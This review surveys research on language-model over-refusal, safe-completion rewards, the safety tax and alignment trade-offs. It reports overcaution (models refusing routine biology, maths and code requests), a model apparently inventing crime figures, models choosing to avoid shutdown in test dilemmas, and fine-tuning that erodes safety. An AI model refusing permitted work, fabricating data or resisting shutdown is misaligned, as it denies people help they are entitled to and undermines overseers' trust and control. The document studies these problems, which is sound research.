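Models struggle to separate harmful from harmless requests partly because harmful training prompts also contain a lot of harmless language. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, give the example of a request for help making a testimonial video in which actors pose as real customers. Only the deception is harmful, but safety training pairs the whole request with a refusal. Making a video, endorsing a product and even the words "Can you help me" can then become cues for refusal. The researchers call these cues refusal triggers.

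To test this, they used GPT-4o to rewrite harmful training prompts, removing only the harmful part. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. They kept a rewritten prompt only if GPT-4o did not refuse it.

They then fine-tuned an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which rarely refuses requests, on harmful prompts paired with refusals and ordinary instructions paired with answers. This training raised the model's refusal rate on the rewritten prompts from 4% to 71%. The rate fell to 45% when GPT-4o paraphrased the prompts so loosely that they lost many original details, which suggests that those details were acting as cues. In a separate test on Llama 2, the harmless requests that the model refused were closer to the triggers in its internal representations than the harmless requests it answered.

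The ordinary instructions, which came from the general dataset Alpaca, did little to prevent over-refusal, probably because a model can distinguish them from the harmful prompts by topic and phrasing, without learning what makes a request harmful. To fix this, Xue and colleagues replace them with the rewritten prompts, paired with helpful answers. The model is then trained on both a harmful and a harmless request about the same filing cabinet, so it has to learn what makes one of them harmful.

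The first four rows of the table show the share of harmless requests that Llama 3 refused, and the last row shows the share of harmful requests it answered.

| Test | Before safety training | Trained with Alpaca | Trained with rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| General conversation (Koala) | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| Mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Database code (SQL-1K) | 1% | 99% | 5% |
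| Harmless requests that look harmful (OR-Bench) | 17% | 99.9% | 59% |
| Harmful requests answered (SorryBench) | 86% | 1% | 8% |

The remedy used 248 harmless examples, compared with about 22,000 from Alpaca. Xue and colleagues write that the remedy brings refusals below their original level, but in these results refusals remain above that level.

We can use the two error rates to estimate how much of the improvement comes from better distinguishing harmless requests from harmful ones. If we assume bell curves, as in the earlier example, the Alpaca-trained model separates general conversation from harmful requests by about 2.0 standard deviations, and the model trained on rewritten prompts by about 2.2. Most of the improvement on general conversation thus seems to come from a higher threshold for refusing, which would also explain why the model answers more harmful requests. For mathematics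 problems, the separation grows from about 0.5 to 3.7, so the model has become much better at distinguishing them from harmful requests. The same calculation for a Qwen 2.5 model shows no improvement in separation for general conversation.

These are rough estimates, partly because the researchers detected refusals by looking for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". A reply without such a phrase counted as an answer even if it contained nothing harmful or useful.

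Another approach is to design the reward to discourage both answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. *AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has the model reason about whether a request is safe before it replies. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for refusing harmful requests and penalizes it for refusing harmless ones. Answers to harmless requests earn a bonus if their quality is above average, which encourages the model to answer well rather than merely avoid refusing. The method needs only a label of harmful or harmless for each training prompt. The researchers report that training increased refusals of harmful requests, reduced refusals of harmless ones, and maintained or improved general performance.

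### Scoring the answer instead of the request

These methods still treat each request as one to answer or refuse. That works poorly for dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful purposes. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows that OpenAI's o3 fully answered a technical question about fireworks but refused another request for the same information because it sounded more suspicious.

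Their alternative, which OpenAI used to train GPT-5, is called safe completion. It scores the model's answer instead of whether the model correctly chose to refuse. Fine-tuning first teaches the model three ways to respond: a full answer, a general answer that leaves out operational details, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

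reward = helpfulness × safety

where both scores range from 0 to 1. An answer can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative. Here is how the reward might compare possible answers to a dual-use request, with invented scores:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operational instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
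| Refusal with safe alternatives | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Answer with some borderline detail | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| General overview | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

OpenAI multiplies the scores, so helpfulness can't compensate for a clearly dangerous answer. If it averaged them, the full instructions would score 0.5, almost as much as a bare refusal, which would score 0.55.

OpenAI also changed the policy behind the safety score. The score used to depend on whether a user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing, but it now depends on whether the answer would make harm materially easier to carry out. For example, the model can give a broad overview of how car thieves operate. Intent still matters, so the model should refuse a user who states a plan to hurt someone, even if the information is general.

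Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Safe completion made answers to dual-use prompts safer, while safety on clearly harmless and clearly malicious prompts stayed about the same. Among safe answers, helpfulness, rated from 1 to 4, rose slightly on harmless and dual-use prompts and by more than one point on malicious ones.

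The large gain on malicious prompts means less than its size suggests, because a model can gain a point just by adding general safety advice to a refusal. A bare refusal scores 1 on this scale, and such advice scores 2. The small gain on harmless prompts is more relevant to over-refusal.

Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, also favored safe completion. They compared the two models' answers to prompts about illicit behavior and rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% for the other model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%.

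GPT-5 improved on o3 by more than this, but the two models differ in many other ways. On prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5's unsafe answers therefore tended to be milder, though these figures don't measure how often either model gave one.

### When a partial answer still helps an attacker

Safe completion relies on the model's ability to remove the dangerous part of an answer and leave something useful. Sometimes the model removes too little. In the controlled experiment, safe completion slightly increased the number of unsafe answers to malicious requests about illicit activity, though Yuan and colleagues suggest that these extra failures were probably mild. The form of the reward may contribute to these failures. In the invented example, an answer with some borderline detail gets a higher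 reward than a refusal with safe alternatives, so training favors the borderline answer when no safe overview is possible.

A similar problem appears in newer models from another developer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 includes an example of a model that declined to give a drug dose for injection but then explained in detail how to inject more safely. The evaluation flagged many responses like this, although they often discouraged drug use. Anthropic describes its grading as deliberately conservative. It is debatable whether all these answers were failures, because the same details could protect someone who will inject anyway and help someone inject who otherwise would not.

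How much a partial answer helps also depends on what the reader already knows. A general overview may be useless to a beginner but give an expert the one idea they are missing. In a new test of influence operations, such as networks of fake personas, Anthropic counts partial help toward a harmful goal as harmful even if the model does not complete the task.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, making refusals more informative and constructive without changing which requests the model refuses.

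### When the same words come from different people

Even a better classifier cannot separate harmless requests from harmful ones when their wording is identical. Yuan and colleagues' examples of dual-use requests include a question about regaining access to an account, which could come from its owner or from someone trying to break in. Suppose 1,000 people send the same question, and 990 of them own the account. A model given only the question can refuse everyone and turn away 990 owners, or answer everyone and help ten intruders. Refusing half of them at random would, on average, turn away 495 owners and help five intruders.

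A classifier that reads only the question cannot do better than these options, because the question does not show whether an owner or an intruder is asking. At a 1% chance of harm, refusing is worthwhile only if helping an intruder is more than 99 times as bad as turning away an owner. People can reasonably disagree about that ratio, and it varies with the kind of harm.

Knowing the purpose of a request can help a model judge whether it is harmless. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, tends to raise concerns about a request's purpose earlier in a conversation than previous models did. But a user may lie about that purpose. According to the September system card, the model behind Fable 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did.

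A developer can also use evidence about who tends to make a request when deciding whether to refuse it. Fable 5.1's safeguards allow users to search for security flaws in source code but block searches in compiled programs, because defenders usually have the source code and attackers often do not. Anthropic acknowledges that this rule also blocks some people who have innocent reasons to examine a compiled program.

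Checking who users are provides stronger evidence. Anthropic gives vetted organizations and individuals access to Mythos 5.1, a version of the same model with fewer restrictions. This could reduce over-refusal for approved users without making the same abilities available to everyone, but it does not help legitimate users who cannot get approval.

### How OpenAI ranks instructions against harm

Developers also publish rules for what a model should do when instructions conflict with safety. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI posted *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced a new version of its public description of how it wants its models to behave. The new version has five core values, which ask models to be faithful to what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and open, respect people's agency, and show care.

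Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, but it does not let users override every safety rule. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users give instructions within both. Minimizing harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of an action, so a request can be unsafe even if it breaks no explicit rule.

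A new part of the Spec explains how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's view of what people want. This could help with dual-use requests, but the model must still judge how much weight to give the context. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, argues that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. Mowshowitz also finds the new version similar in substance to the old one.

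The Spec also describes intended behavior, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully match it, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (凤凰网, 2026).

### Sending requests to a weaker model

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it made false alarms less disruptive by replacing some refusals with answers from a weaker model. Separate classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by collecting its answers. If a classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user receives a notice.

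A harmless user therefore loses some answer quality but may still get help. This lowers R in the formula above, which makes it reasonable to flag more requests. Anthropic set the classifiers cautiously, saying it preferred releasing early with overly broad safeguards to waiting longer.

In early data, fewer than 5% of sessions switched to Opus. That average is a poor guide to biologists' experience, because Anthropic initially sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus. Silicon Canals reported that the affected questions included routine ones about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines and cancer. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August the company reduced its biology blocks by about 85% to limit such false alarms, while continuing to block areas such as virology and toxicology.

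Telling users about safeguards can increase false alarms. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz quotes an apology from Anthropic for initially making some safeguards invisible. The company had chosen invisible safeguards because it could target them more narrowly. Visible ones are easier to work around, so the company expected them to block more harmless requests until its classifiers improved.

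Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but more than Opus 5's. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the November models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are again one underlying model with two levels of safeguards.

### Current over-refusal rates

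In Anthropic's own tests, recent Claude models rarely refuse clearly harmless requests. The September system card reports results for 16 sensitive subject areas in seven languages. Each cell below gives the result without a system prompt, then the result with the instructions Anthropic adds on claude.ai. The first column of results is calculated from the published shares of harmless responses.

| Model | Harmful requests with an unsafe response | Harmless requests refused |
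|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.3%, 0.5% | 0%, 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.7%, 1.5% | 0.09%, 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.3%, 0.8% | 0.59%, 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.1%, 0.5% | 0.01%, 0.59% |

The website's instructions made every model less likely to respond unsafely and more likely to refuse harmless requests. The instructions seem to have lowered the threshold for refusal. The trade-off was favorable on these tests, where Fable 5.1's unsafe responses fell by almost five percentage points and its over-refusals rose by about a third of a point. But most real requests are harmless, so even a small rise in over-refusals could affect many people.

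With these instructions, Fable 5.1 refused fewer harmless requests and gave fewer unsafe responses than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 could therefore have refused fewer harmless requests without giving more unsafe responses.

These rates depend heavily on the choice of test. In August 2025, Anthropic reported an over-refusal rate of 0.08% for Claude Opus 4.1 on an earlier version of its test. RefusalBench, a public leaderboard, lists refusal rates of 32% to 33% on its benign prompts for the later models Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The two sets of prompts presumably differ in how closely the harmless requests resemble harmful ones.

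RefusalBench also treats refusing dual-use prompts as desirable. Grok 4.20 refused 82% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 17%, although both refused only 3% to 4% of benign prompts. Under safe completion, a partial answer to a dual-use prompt could be better than a refusal, so a lower refusal rate would not necessarily be worse.

Anthropic ran its tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production. Fable 5.1's score of 0% therefore shows that the model itself did not refuse the harmless requests in the tests, but the classifiers used in production could still block a harmless request.

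## What safety training costs in ability and truthfulness

Safety training can also weaken skills unrelated to harmful requests, such as mathematics, a loss researchers call the safety tax. Published measurements range from no loss to two-thirds of a model's reasoning score, and much of that range comes from differences in training recipes.

### Measuring the tax

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the tax by comparing a model's reasoning before and after safety training:

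J_r(θ) = E[ R_r(x, y) ]

T_r = max( J_r(θ₀) − J_r(θ), 0 )

Here x is an ordinary reasoning problem, y is the model's answer and R_r is the score for that answer. The model's parameters are θ₀ before safety training and θ afterwards. The tax is five percentage points if average accuracy falls from 60% to 55%, and zero if it rises from 60% to 63%.

Because this definition ignores gains, averaging the tax over many models can exaggerate it. Suppose safety training had no real effect, but chance made the before-and-after difference vary with a standard deviation of two points. The average tax would still be about 0.8 points. Averaging signed changes, which count gains as well as losses, avoids this problem.

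The definition also leaves open whether a tax must exist. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), by contrast, defines the safety tax as a loss that safety fine-tuning "inevitably" causes. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported that RLHF lowered small models' scores on general tests but kept larger models' scores level or raised them slightly. The survey describes later work by Lin and colleagues (not the FLAME team) in which RLHF made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering.

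The best-known measurements for models trained to reason at length come from *Safety Tax*, by Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe answers. One dataset, DirectRefusal, paired every question with the same short reasoning and a plain refusal. The other, a sample from SafeChain, had long reasoning written by a DeepSeek model.

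| Model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers to harmful questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B, then DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B, then SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Safety training with DirectRefusal lowered the model's average score on three reasoning tests by 30.9 points, leaving it worse at reasoning than before it learned to reason at length. Training with SafeChain lowered the average by 7.1 points. That figure is less certain because one of the tests has only 30 problems, and three extra mistakes on it account for almost half of the loss.

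Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. But their recipe was unusually likely to cause damage. Both datasets contained only harmful questions, and the model trained on each example five times, so DirectRefusal gave it 5,000 rounds of practice at barely reasoning. Models also sometimes lost ability without becoming safer. A third model, LIMO-32B, lost eight points on a science test after SafeChain training, while its rate of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%.

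### Training answers from another source

Training on SafeChain reduced DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's ability much less than that of the other models. It lost only one point on the science test, and Huang and colleagues suggested that this was because a related model had written the training answers. If so, safety training would reduce ability partly by making a model imitate an unfamiliar way of reasoning.

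In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this by having a model put safety data into its own words before it was trained on the data. Before this training, the model, s1.1-7B, averaged 57.8% accuracy on reasoning and gave safe responses to 38.3% of harmful prompts. Each cell in the table gives the result for the original data, then for the reworded data.

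| Safety data | Reasoning accuracy | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5%, 48.7% | 99.5%, 96.3% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1%, 42.3% | 98.4%, 98.4% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7%, 44.1% | 98.4%, 98.1% |

Rewording recovered most of the lost reasoning ability for DirectRefusal and more than half for R1-ACT, with little loss of safety. It recovered much less for STAR-1. DirectRefusal and R1-ACT use rigid templates for their reasoning, while STAR-1's reasoning is more deliberative, so rewording may help partly by breaking up repetitive text.

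In another experiment, Xie and colleagues varied the share of 600 DirectRefusal examples that the model had reworded. Accuracy rose from 29.0% with none reworded to 66.4% with all reworded. However, accuracy was only 16.4% in a companion experiment with what appears to be the same starting point, 600 original examples, so individual results may vary a good deal between runs.

In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) have the model write its own safety training data. They add a refusal instruction to each harmful prompt, let the model reason and answer, and keep the answers that a safety classifier accepts. The model answers harmless prompts as usual. They then train the model on both sets without the added instruction.

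They justify this by separating the change that safety requires from the change that comes from borrowing another model's answers. For any set of training answers that all pass the classifier,

KL( r ‖ p ) = −log α + KL( r ‖ p⁺ )

Here p is the model's original distribution of answers to a prompt, r is the distribution of training answers, α is the share of the model's own answers that pass, and p⁺ is the distribution of those passing answers. The first term is unavoidable, and the second is zero if the training answers come from p⁺. For a harmful prompt that the model answers safely 5% of the time, the unavoidable term is 3.0. For a harmless prompt with a 99% pass rate, it is 0.01, so nearly all the change that borrowed answers cause there is unnecessary. The formula measures how far the answers move, not how much ability the model loses. ThinkSafe doesn't reach the minimum on harmful prompts,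 because the added instruction changes how the model refuses.

ThinkSafe raised average reasoning accuracy in four of seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and lowered it by at most one point in the other three. When Lee and colleagues swapped training data between two models of similar size from different families, both lost reasoning ability, one by 22.6 points. A difference in strength between the two models could explain one of these losses but not both, so the source of the answers seems to matter.

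*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that even a model's own answers become a poor match for it if they are all written before training, because training changes the model. In the paper's method, OPSA, the model keeps writing new answers throughout training. A frozen copy of the model, which is also given a safety instruction, assigns probabilities for each next token, and training moves the model's probabilities toward the copy's. On harmful prompts, the two sets of probabilities differ most over roughly the first ten tokens, where an answer turns toward compliance or refusal, so the rest of the answer needs little correction.

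The table shows the change in average reasoning score from each starting model, in percentage points, calculated from the published averages.

| Model | SafeChain | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | −12.7 | −7.4 | −3.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −5.1 | −3.6 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.2 | −0.7 | +2.5 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | −1.4 | −3.6 | −0.3 |
| R1-Distill-8B | −3.5 | −1.9 | −1.2 |

OPSA also beat ThinkSafe on a combined safety score, which counts both harmful answers and over-refusals. The largest gains were 8.85 points for R1-Distill-1.5B and 5.49 for Qwen3-0.6B.

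OPSA reduced the loss of ability from safety training but didn't eliminate it. The two increases in reasoning scores came from programming tests, and both models' scores in mathematics and science fell slightly. Qwen3-1.7B, for example, fell from 91.3% to 87.4% on MATH-500. SafeChain raised Qwen3-8B's score on one of the programming tests by almost as much as OPSA did, so that gain probably has little to do with OPSA.

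ThinkSafe also did worse here than in its own paper. One likely reason is that Fu and colleagues trained all of each model's parameters, whereas Lee and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains small added matrices. Even DirectRefusal, also trained with LoRA, lowered scores by at most five points in Lee and colleagues' tests. The loss therefore seems to depend on how much training can change the network, as well as on who wrote the answers.

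Generating new answers throughout training is slow. When Lee and colleagues tried a similar method on Qwen3-0.6B, it reached an average reasoning score of 45.7% after 37 hours, while ThinkSafe reached 44.0% after three. Adding a KL penalty on harmless prompts raised ThinkSafe's score to 45.5% in about three and a half hours, so the penalty gave most of the benefit, at least in that model.

### Overlap with general skills

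Training changes a model in small steps, each in the direction that most improves the current objective. A step that makes the model safer may also weaken some other skill. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use orthogonal gradient projection to try to remove the part of each step that weakens other skills.

Imagine a network with only two parameters. A general skill improves fastest in the direction g = (1, 0), and safety training calls for the step s = (−3, 4). For small steps, the skill changes in proportion to the inner product s·g, which is −3, so this step would weaken it. The method subtracts the part of s that lies along g:

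s′ = s − ( s·g / g·g ) · g = (−3, 4) + 3 · (1, 0) = (0, 4)

The new step leaves the skill unchanged, to a first approximation. It still delivers 16/25, or 64%, of the original step's improvement in safety.

Some safety steps help the general skill. If the safety step s were (3, 4), orthogonal projection would still reduce it to (0, 4), discarding the helpful first component. The version in *SAVeR²* changes a step only when it conflicts with the skill, so it would leave (3, 4) unchanged.

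In a real network, Sun and colleagues use 100 to 200 examples of each general ability to estimate which directions to protect, and they recalculate these directions regularly. The table shows some of their results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. SimpleQA tests short factual answers, IFEval tests instruction following, and a higher StrongReject score means a safer model.

| Safety training | SimpleQA | IFEval | StrongReject |
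|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3% | 64.3% | 44.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.8% | 57.3% | 90.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning with projection | 3.6% | 63.0% | 87.4% |
| DPO | 1.6% | 63.2% | 63.6% |
| DPO with projection | 3.4% | 63.4% | 72.6% |

With supervised fine-tuning, projection recovered almost all the lost ability on these two tests but lowered the safety score by three points. With DPO, projection improved all three scores, so DPO without projection was not Pareto-optimal on these measures.

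The drop on SimpleQA suggests that safety training can also reduce factual accuracy. But accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model gave more false answers or attempted fewer questions. The model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by only 1.5 points after supervised fine-tuning, so it probably kept much of its knowledge.

The best evidence for the overlap explanation is that projection mainly protects the abilities it targets. When Sun and colleagues protected only a direction for helpfulness during DPO, SimpleQA accuracy recovered to just 1.9%, compared with 3.2% when they protected only a direction for truthfulness. Supervised fine-tuning also lowered the score on a test of robustness to altered text from 77.6% to 69.5%, and projection raised it only to 69.7%. Sun and colleagues therefore treat overlap as one of several causes of these losses.

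*SAVeR²* reports better safety without a loss of general reasoning in models with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters. The method combines projection with continued training on mathematics, programming and other tasks, and that training may itself preserve much of the reasoning.

### Adding safety late

The tax could also arise because developers add safety after a model's other abilities have formed. If so, teaching good behavior during pretraining should reduce the tax. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. About 1% of the training text was synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well in high-stakes situations.

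The researchers tested the models on questions with two possible actions, such as accepting or avoiding a shutdown. The base model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the one trained with the added documents chose it 9% of the time. On questions from sources the researchers had not used to write the documents, the rates were 40% and 6%. After identical post-training and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the rates were 34% for the model trained on ordinary text and 9% for the one trained with the added documents.

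The average score on seven ability tests was 0.49 without the documents and 0.45 when they appeared throughout training. When the researchers added them only in the last tenth or the last hundredth of base-model training, it was 0.47. Scores therefore fell most when the documents were included from the start, the opposite of what the late-safety explanation predicts. Adding the documents late also kept most of the benefit. In one comparison after post-training, misalignment was 13.2% when the documents appeared throughout and 15.2% when they appeared only at the end.

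The study by Tice and colleagues gives only indirect evidence on the safety tax. They trained one model per condition, so a two-point difference could be chance. They measured what the models chose in imagined dilemmas, not whether they refused harmful requests. All the models also received the same safety data in post-training, so the experiment can't show whether earlier training would make that stage unnecessary.

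Models trained to reason can still be safe. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compares 32 models and finds that the three most resistant to attack all use built-in reasoning. It also warns that post-training and distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, may weaken safety.

### When harmless training erodes safety

Calculating which directions to protect only once, at the start of training, may not be enough to preserve a skill. When Sun and colleagues never updated those directions, SimpleQA accuracy after DPO was 1.5%, no better than without projection. The directions that mattered had evidently changed as the model learned.

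Springer, Lee and colleagues (*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, 2026) argue that a similar change explains why fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens a model's safety. They see this fragility as an intrinsic geometric property of gradient descent that better data can't remove.

A second two-parameter example shows the argument. Suppose that moving the parameter y away from zero reduces safety by λy²/2, while x has no effect on safety. Both start at zero, and a new task has the loss −x − cxy, where c is positive. At first, the quickest way to reduce this loss is to increase x alone, so the task looks harmless. But as x grows, training also starts to push y upward with a force of about cx. After a short training time t,

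x ≈ t, y ≈ ct²/2, loss of safety ≈ λc²t⁴/8

Doubling the training time multiplies the loss of safety by 16, so a smooth process can look like a sudden collapse.

Springer and colleagues prove that early in training, safety falls at least in proportion to the fourth power of training time if three conditions hold. Safety must depend on a few sharply curved directions, the new task must start out nearly perpendicular to them, and the curvature of the task's loss must bend the model's path toward them. The researchers found evidence for the first condition in real models. They did not measure the third because it requires too much computation, so the proof doesn't establish how often ordinary fine-tuning causes this collapse.

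Their experiments provide weaker support. They fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and calculated how far each model had moved in the directions most important for safety. With full fine-tuning, larger movements generally accompanied more harmful behavior, with one clear exception. With LoRA, the relationship was unclear. Even a perfect relationship would not show that curvature had caused the movement.

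The proof also assumes that training optimizes only for the new task. In the example, removing the push on y at every step would keep y at zero. Springer and colleagues accept that a projection could work if it continuously tracked the sensitive directions. In the DPO experiment above, recalculating the directions every five steps raised SimpleQA accuracy to 3.4%. That experiment protected general skills rather than safety, but the proof applies to any skill that meets its conditions, so it could also help explain the safety tax. The proof establishes a danger only for fine-tuning without continued protection, which developers can choose to provide.

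### Truthfulness and refusal

In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) found that steering a model's internal activity toward truthful answers made it more likely to comply with harmful requests. They attribute this to some attention heads contributing to both false answers and refusals. Truthfulness and refusal don't inherently conflict, because a model can refuse a request without saying anything false.

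Truthfulness and refusal both changed a little under mild steering and a great deal under strong steering. Refusal could have weakened simply because strong steering damages the model in general. The model's higher truthfulness score is evidence against this, but a better test would be to steer the model equally strongly in an unrelated direction and see whether it still refuses.

A model that is more willing to answer can also seem more truthful. In the paper's illustration, one model refuses a sensitive question about crime, and a "truth-seeking" one answers with six crime rates. All six end in 44.6 or 44.9, which suggests that the model invented them.

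Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a remedy, which is to identify the internal features associated with refusal and prevent fine-tuning from changing them. They report that this preserved both refusal and performance on ordinary tasks. As with creativity and factuality, two behaviors can share components without improvement in one having to worsen the other.

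## Measuring and balancing several aims at once

A single released model has to be acceptably factual, helpful, safe and varied in its output. Most experiments on trade-offs measure only two of these aims, so they can miss a decline in a third. In one comparison of several training methods, none scored best on all five measures. Developers therefore need a rule for balancing the aims, and their choice of rule can change which model they select.

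### Four training methods on five measures

Janiak, Moska and colleagues began with a LLaMA-7B model fine-tuned on general instructions. They then trained copies of it on a mixture of general and safety data, using DPO and three other methods:

- PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF.
- KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) learns from single answers marked as good or bad.
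- ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) combines supervised fine-tuning with a preference term and uses no reference model.

Like Kirk and colleagues, they also tested best-of-16 sampling from the fine-tuned model, with PPO's reward model choosing the answer.

A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, acted as the judge and compared most answers with reference answers. The factuality and conciseness scores are each the share of answers it judged at least as good as the reference. Proactivity measures whether a model that refuses a harmful request also offers safe alternatives or guidance. Expert annotators checked 1,920 answers and agreed with the judge 98.4% of the time on safety and 84.8% on proactivity. Janiak and colleagues single out these two figures as especially high, so agreement on the other measures was presumably lower.

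The table gives results at a temperature of 1 on prompts from outside the training data. The score in the last column comes from comparing the embeddings of 16 answers to each prompt, and a higher score means the answers vary more in meaning.

| Training | Factuality | Conciseness | Proactivity | Harmful requests answered | Diversity of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 60.5% | 48.7% | 9.9% | 58.1% | 0.288 |
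| Best of 16 | 62.6% | 33.5% | 20.2% | 45.3% | not reported |
| PPO | 58.9% | 56.1% | 46.1% | 17.9% | 0.302 |
| DPO | 66.2% | 25.6% | 63.2% | 11.0% | 0.261 |
| KTO | 66.9% | 31.9% | 36.8% | 28.6% | 0.195 |
| ORPO | 62.1% | 44.1% | 22.7% | 41.6% | 0.308 |

DPO was the safest method here but also the most long-winded. PPO was the most concise and the second safest, but the least factual. On a second set of harmful requests, models trained with PPO and DPO each answered about 2%, while ORPO models answered 46%.

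The six rows rank in almost exactly the reverse order on factuality as on conciseness. The scoring may explain part of this, because the factuality score covers completeness as well as accuracy, which favors long answers. For summaries, the researchers instead used a classifier that detects unsupported claims, and the four methods all scored between 80.5% and 81.2%. The apparent conflict between factuality and brevity could therefore come largely from how the judge defined factuality.

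The evidence on diversity is also mixed. Janiak and colleagues report that every method except ORPO made answers less varied than supervised fine-tuning did. But PPO's answers were more varied than supervised fine-tuning's on two of the four test sets, and its average was almost the same (0.279 against 0.282). DPO averaged 0.264 and KTO 0.240. They conclude that developers can largely offset lost diversity by adjusting the temperature. Raising it from 0.1 to 1 nearly tripled DPO's diversity score without reducing factuality. However, at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged, DPO was still less varied than the model it started from.

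No method in the table is worse than another on every measure, so all of them are on the Pareto frontier. This is weak evidence that they are good, because if all the scores were random, a given method would beat another on all five measures only once in 32 comparisons. PPO, for example, beats supervised fine-tuning on four measures and loses on factuality by 1.6 points, which could easily be chance on a test of 805 prompts.

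The study can't establish which method is best in general because it used one 7-billion-parameter base model from 2023 and essentially one setting for each method. The setting matters because letting PPO move the model further from its starting point caused a steep rise in wrongful refusals, which led the researchers to limit that movement. A fairer comparison would train each method at many settings and compare the resulting frontiers.

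### Whose ratings count

People disagree about what is harmful, so a developer also has to decide whose judgments to train on. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate an uncensored chatbot's answers to prompts about gender. Each person rated five answers on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Ratings of the same answer differed in 85% of cases. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

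The researchers then used these ratings to fine-tune seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and GPT-4o-mini scored the models' output. Models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 percentage points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives'.

The way the researchers handled disagreement had a larger effect:

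| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 24.2 points |
| Average rating for each answer | 22.9 points |
| Majority rating for each answer | 15.8 points |
| First rater's rating only | 14.6 points |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | 3.9 points |

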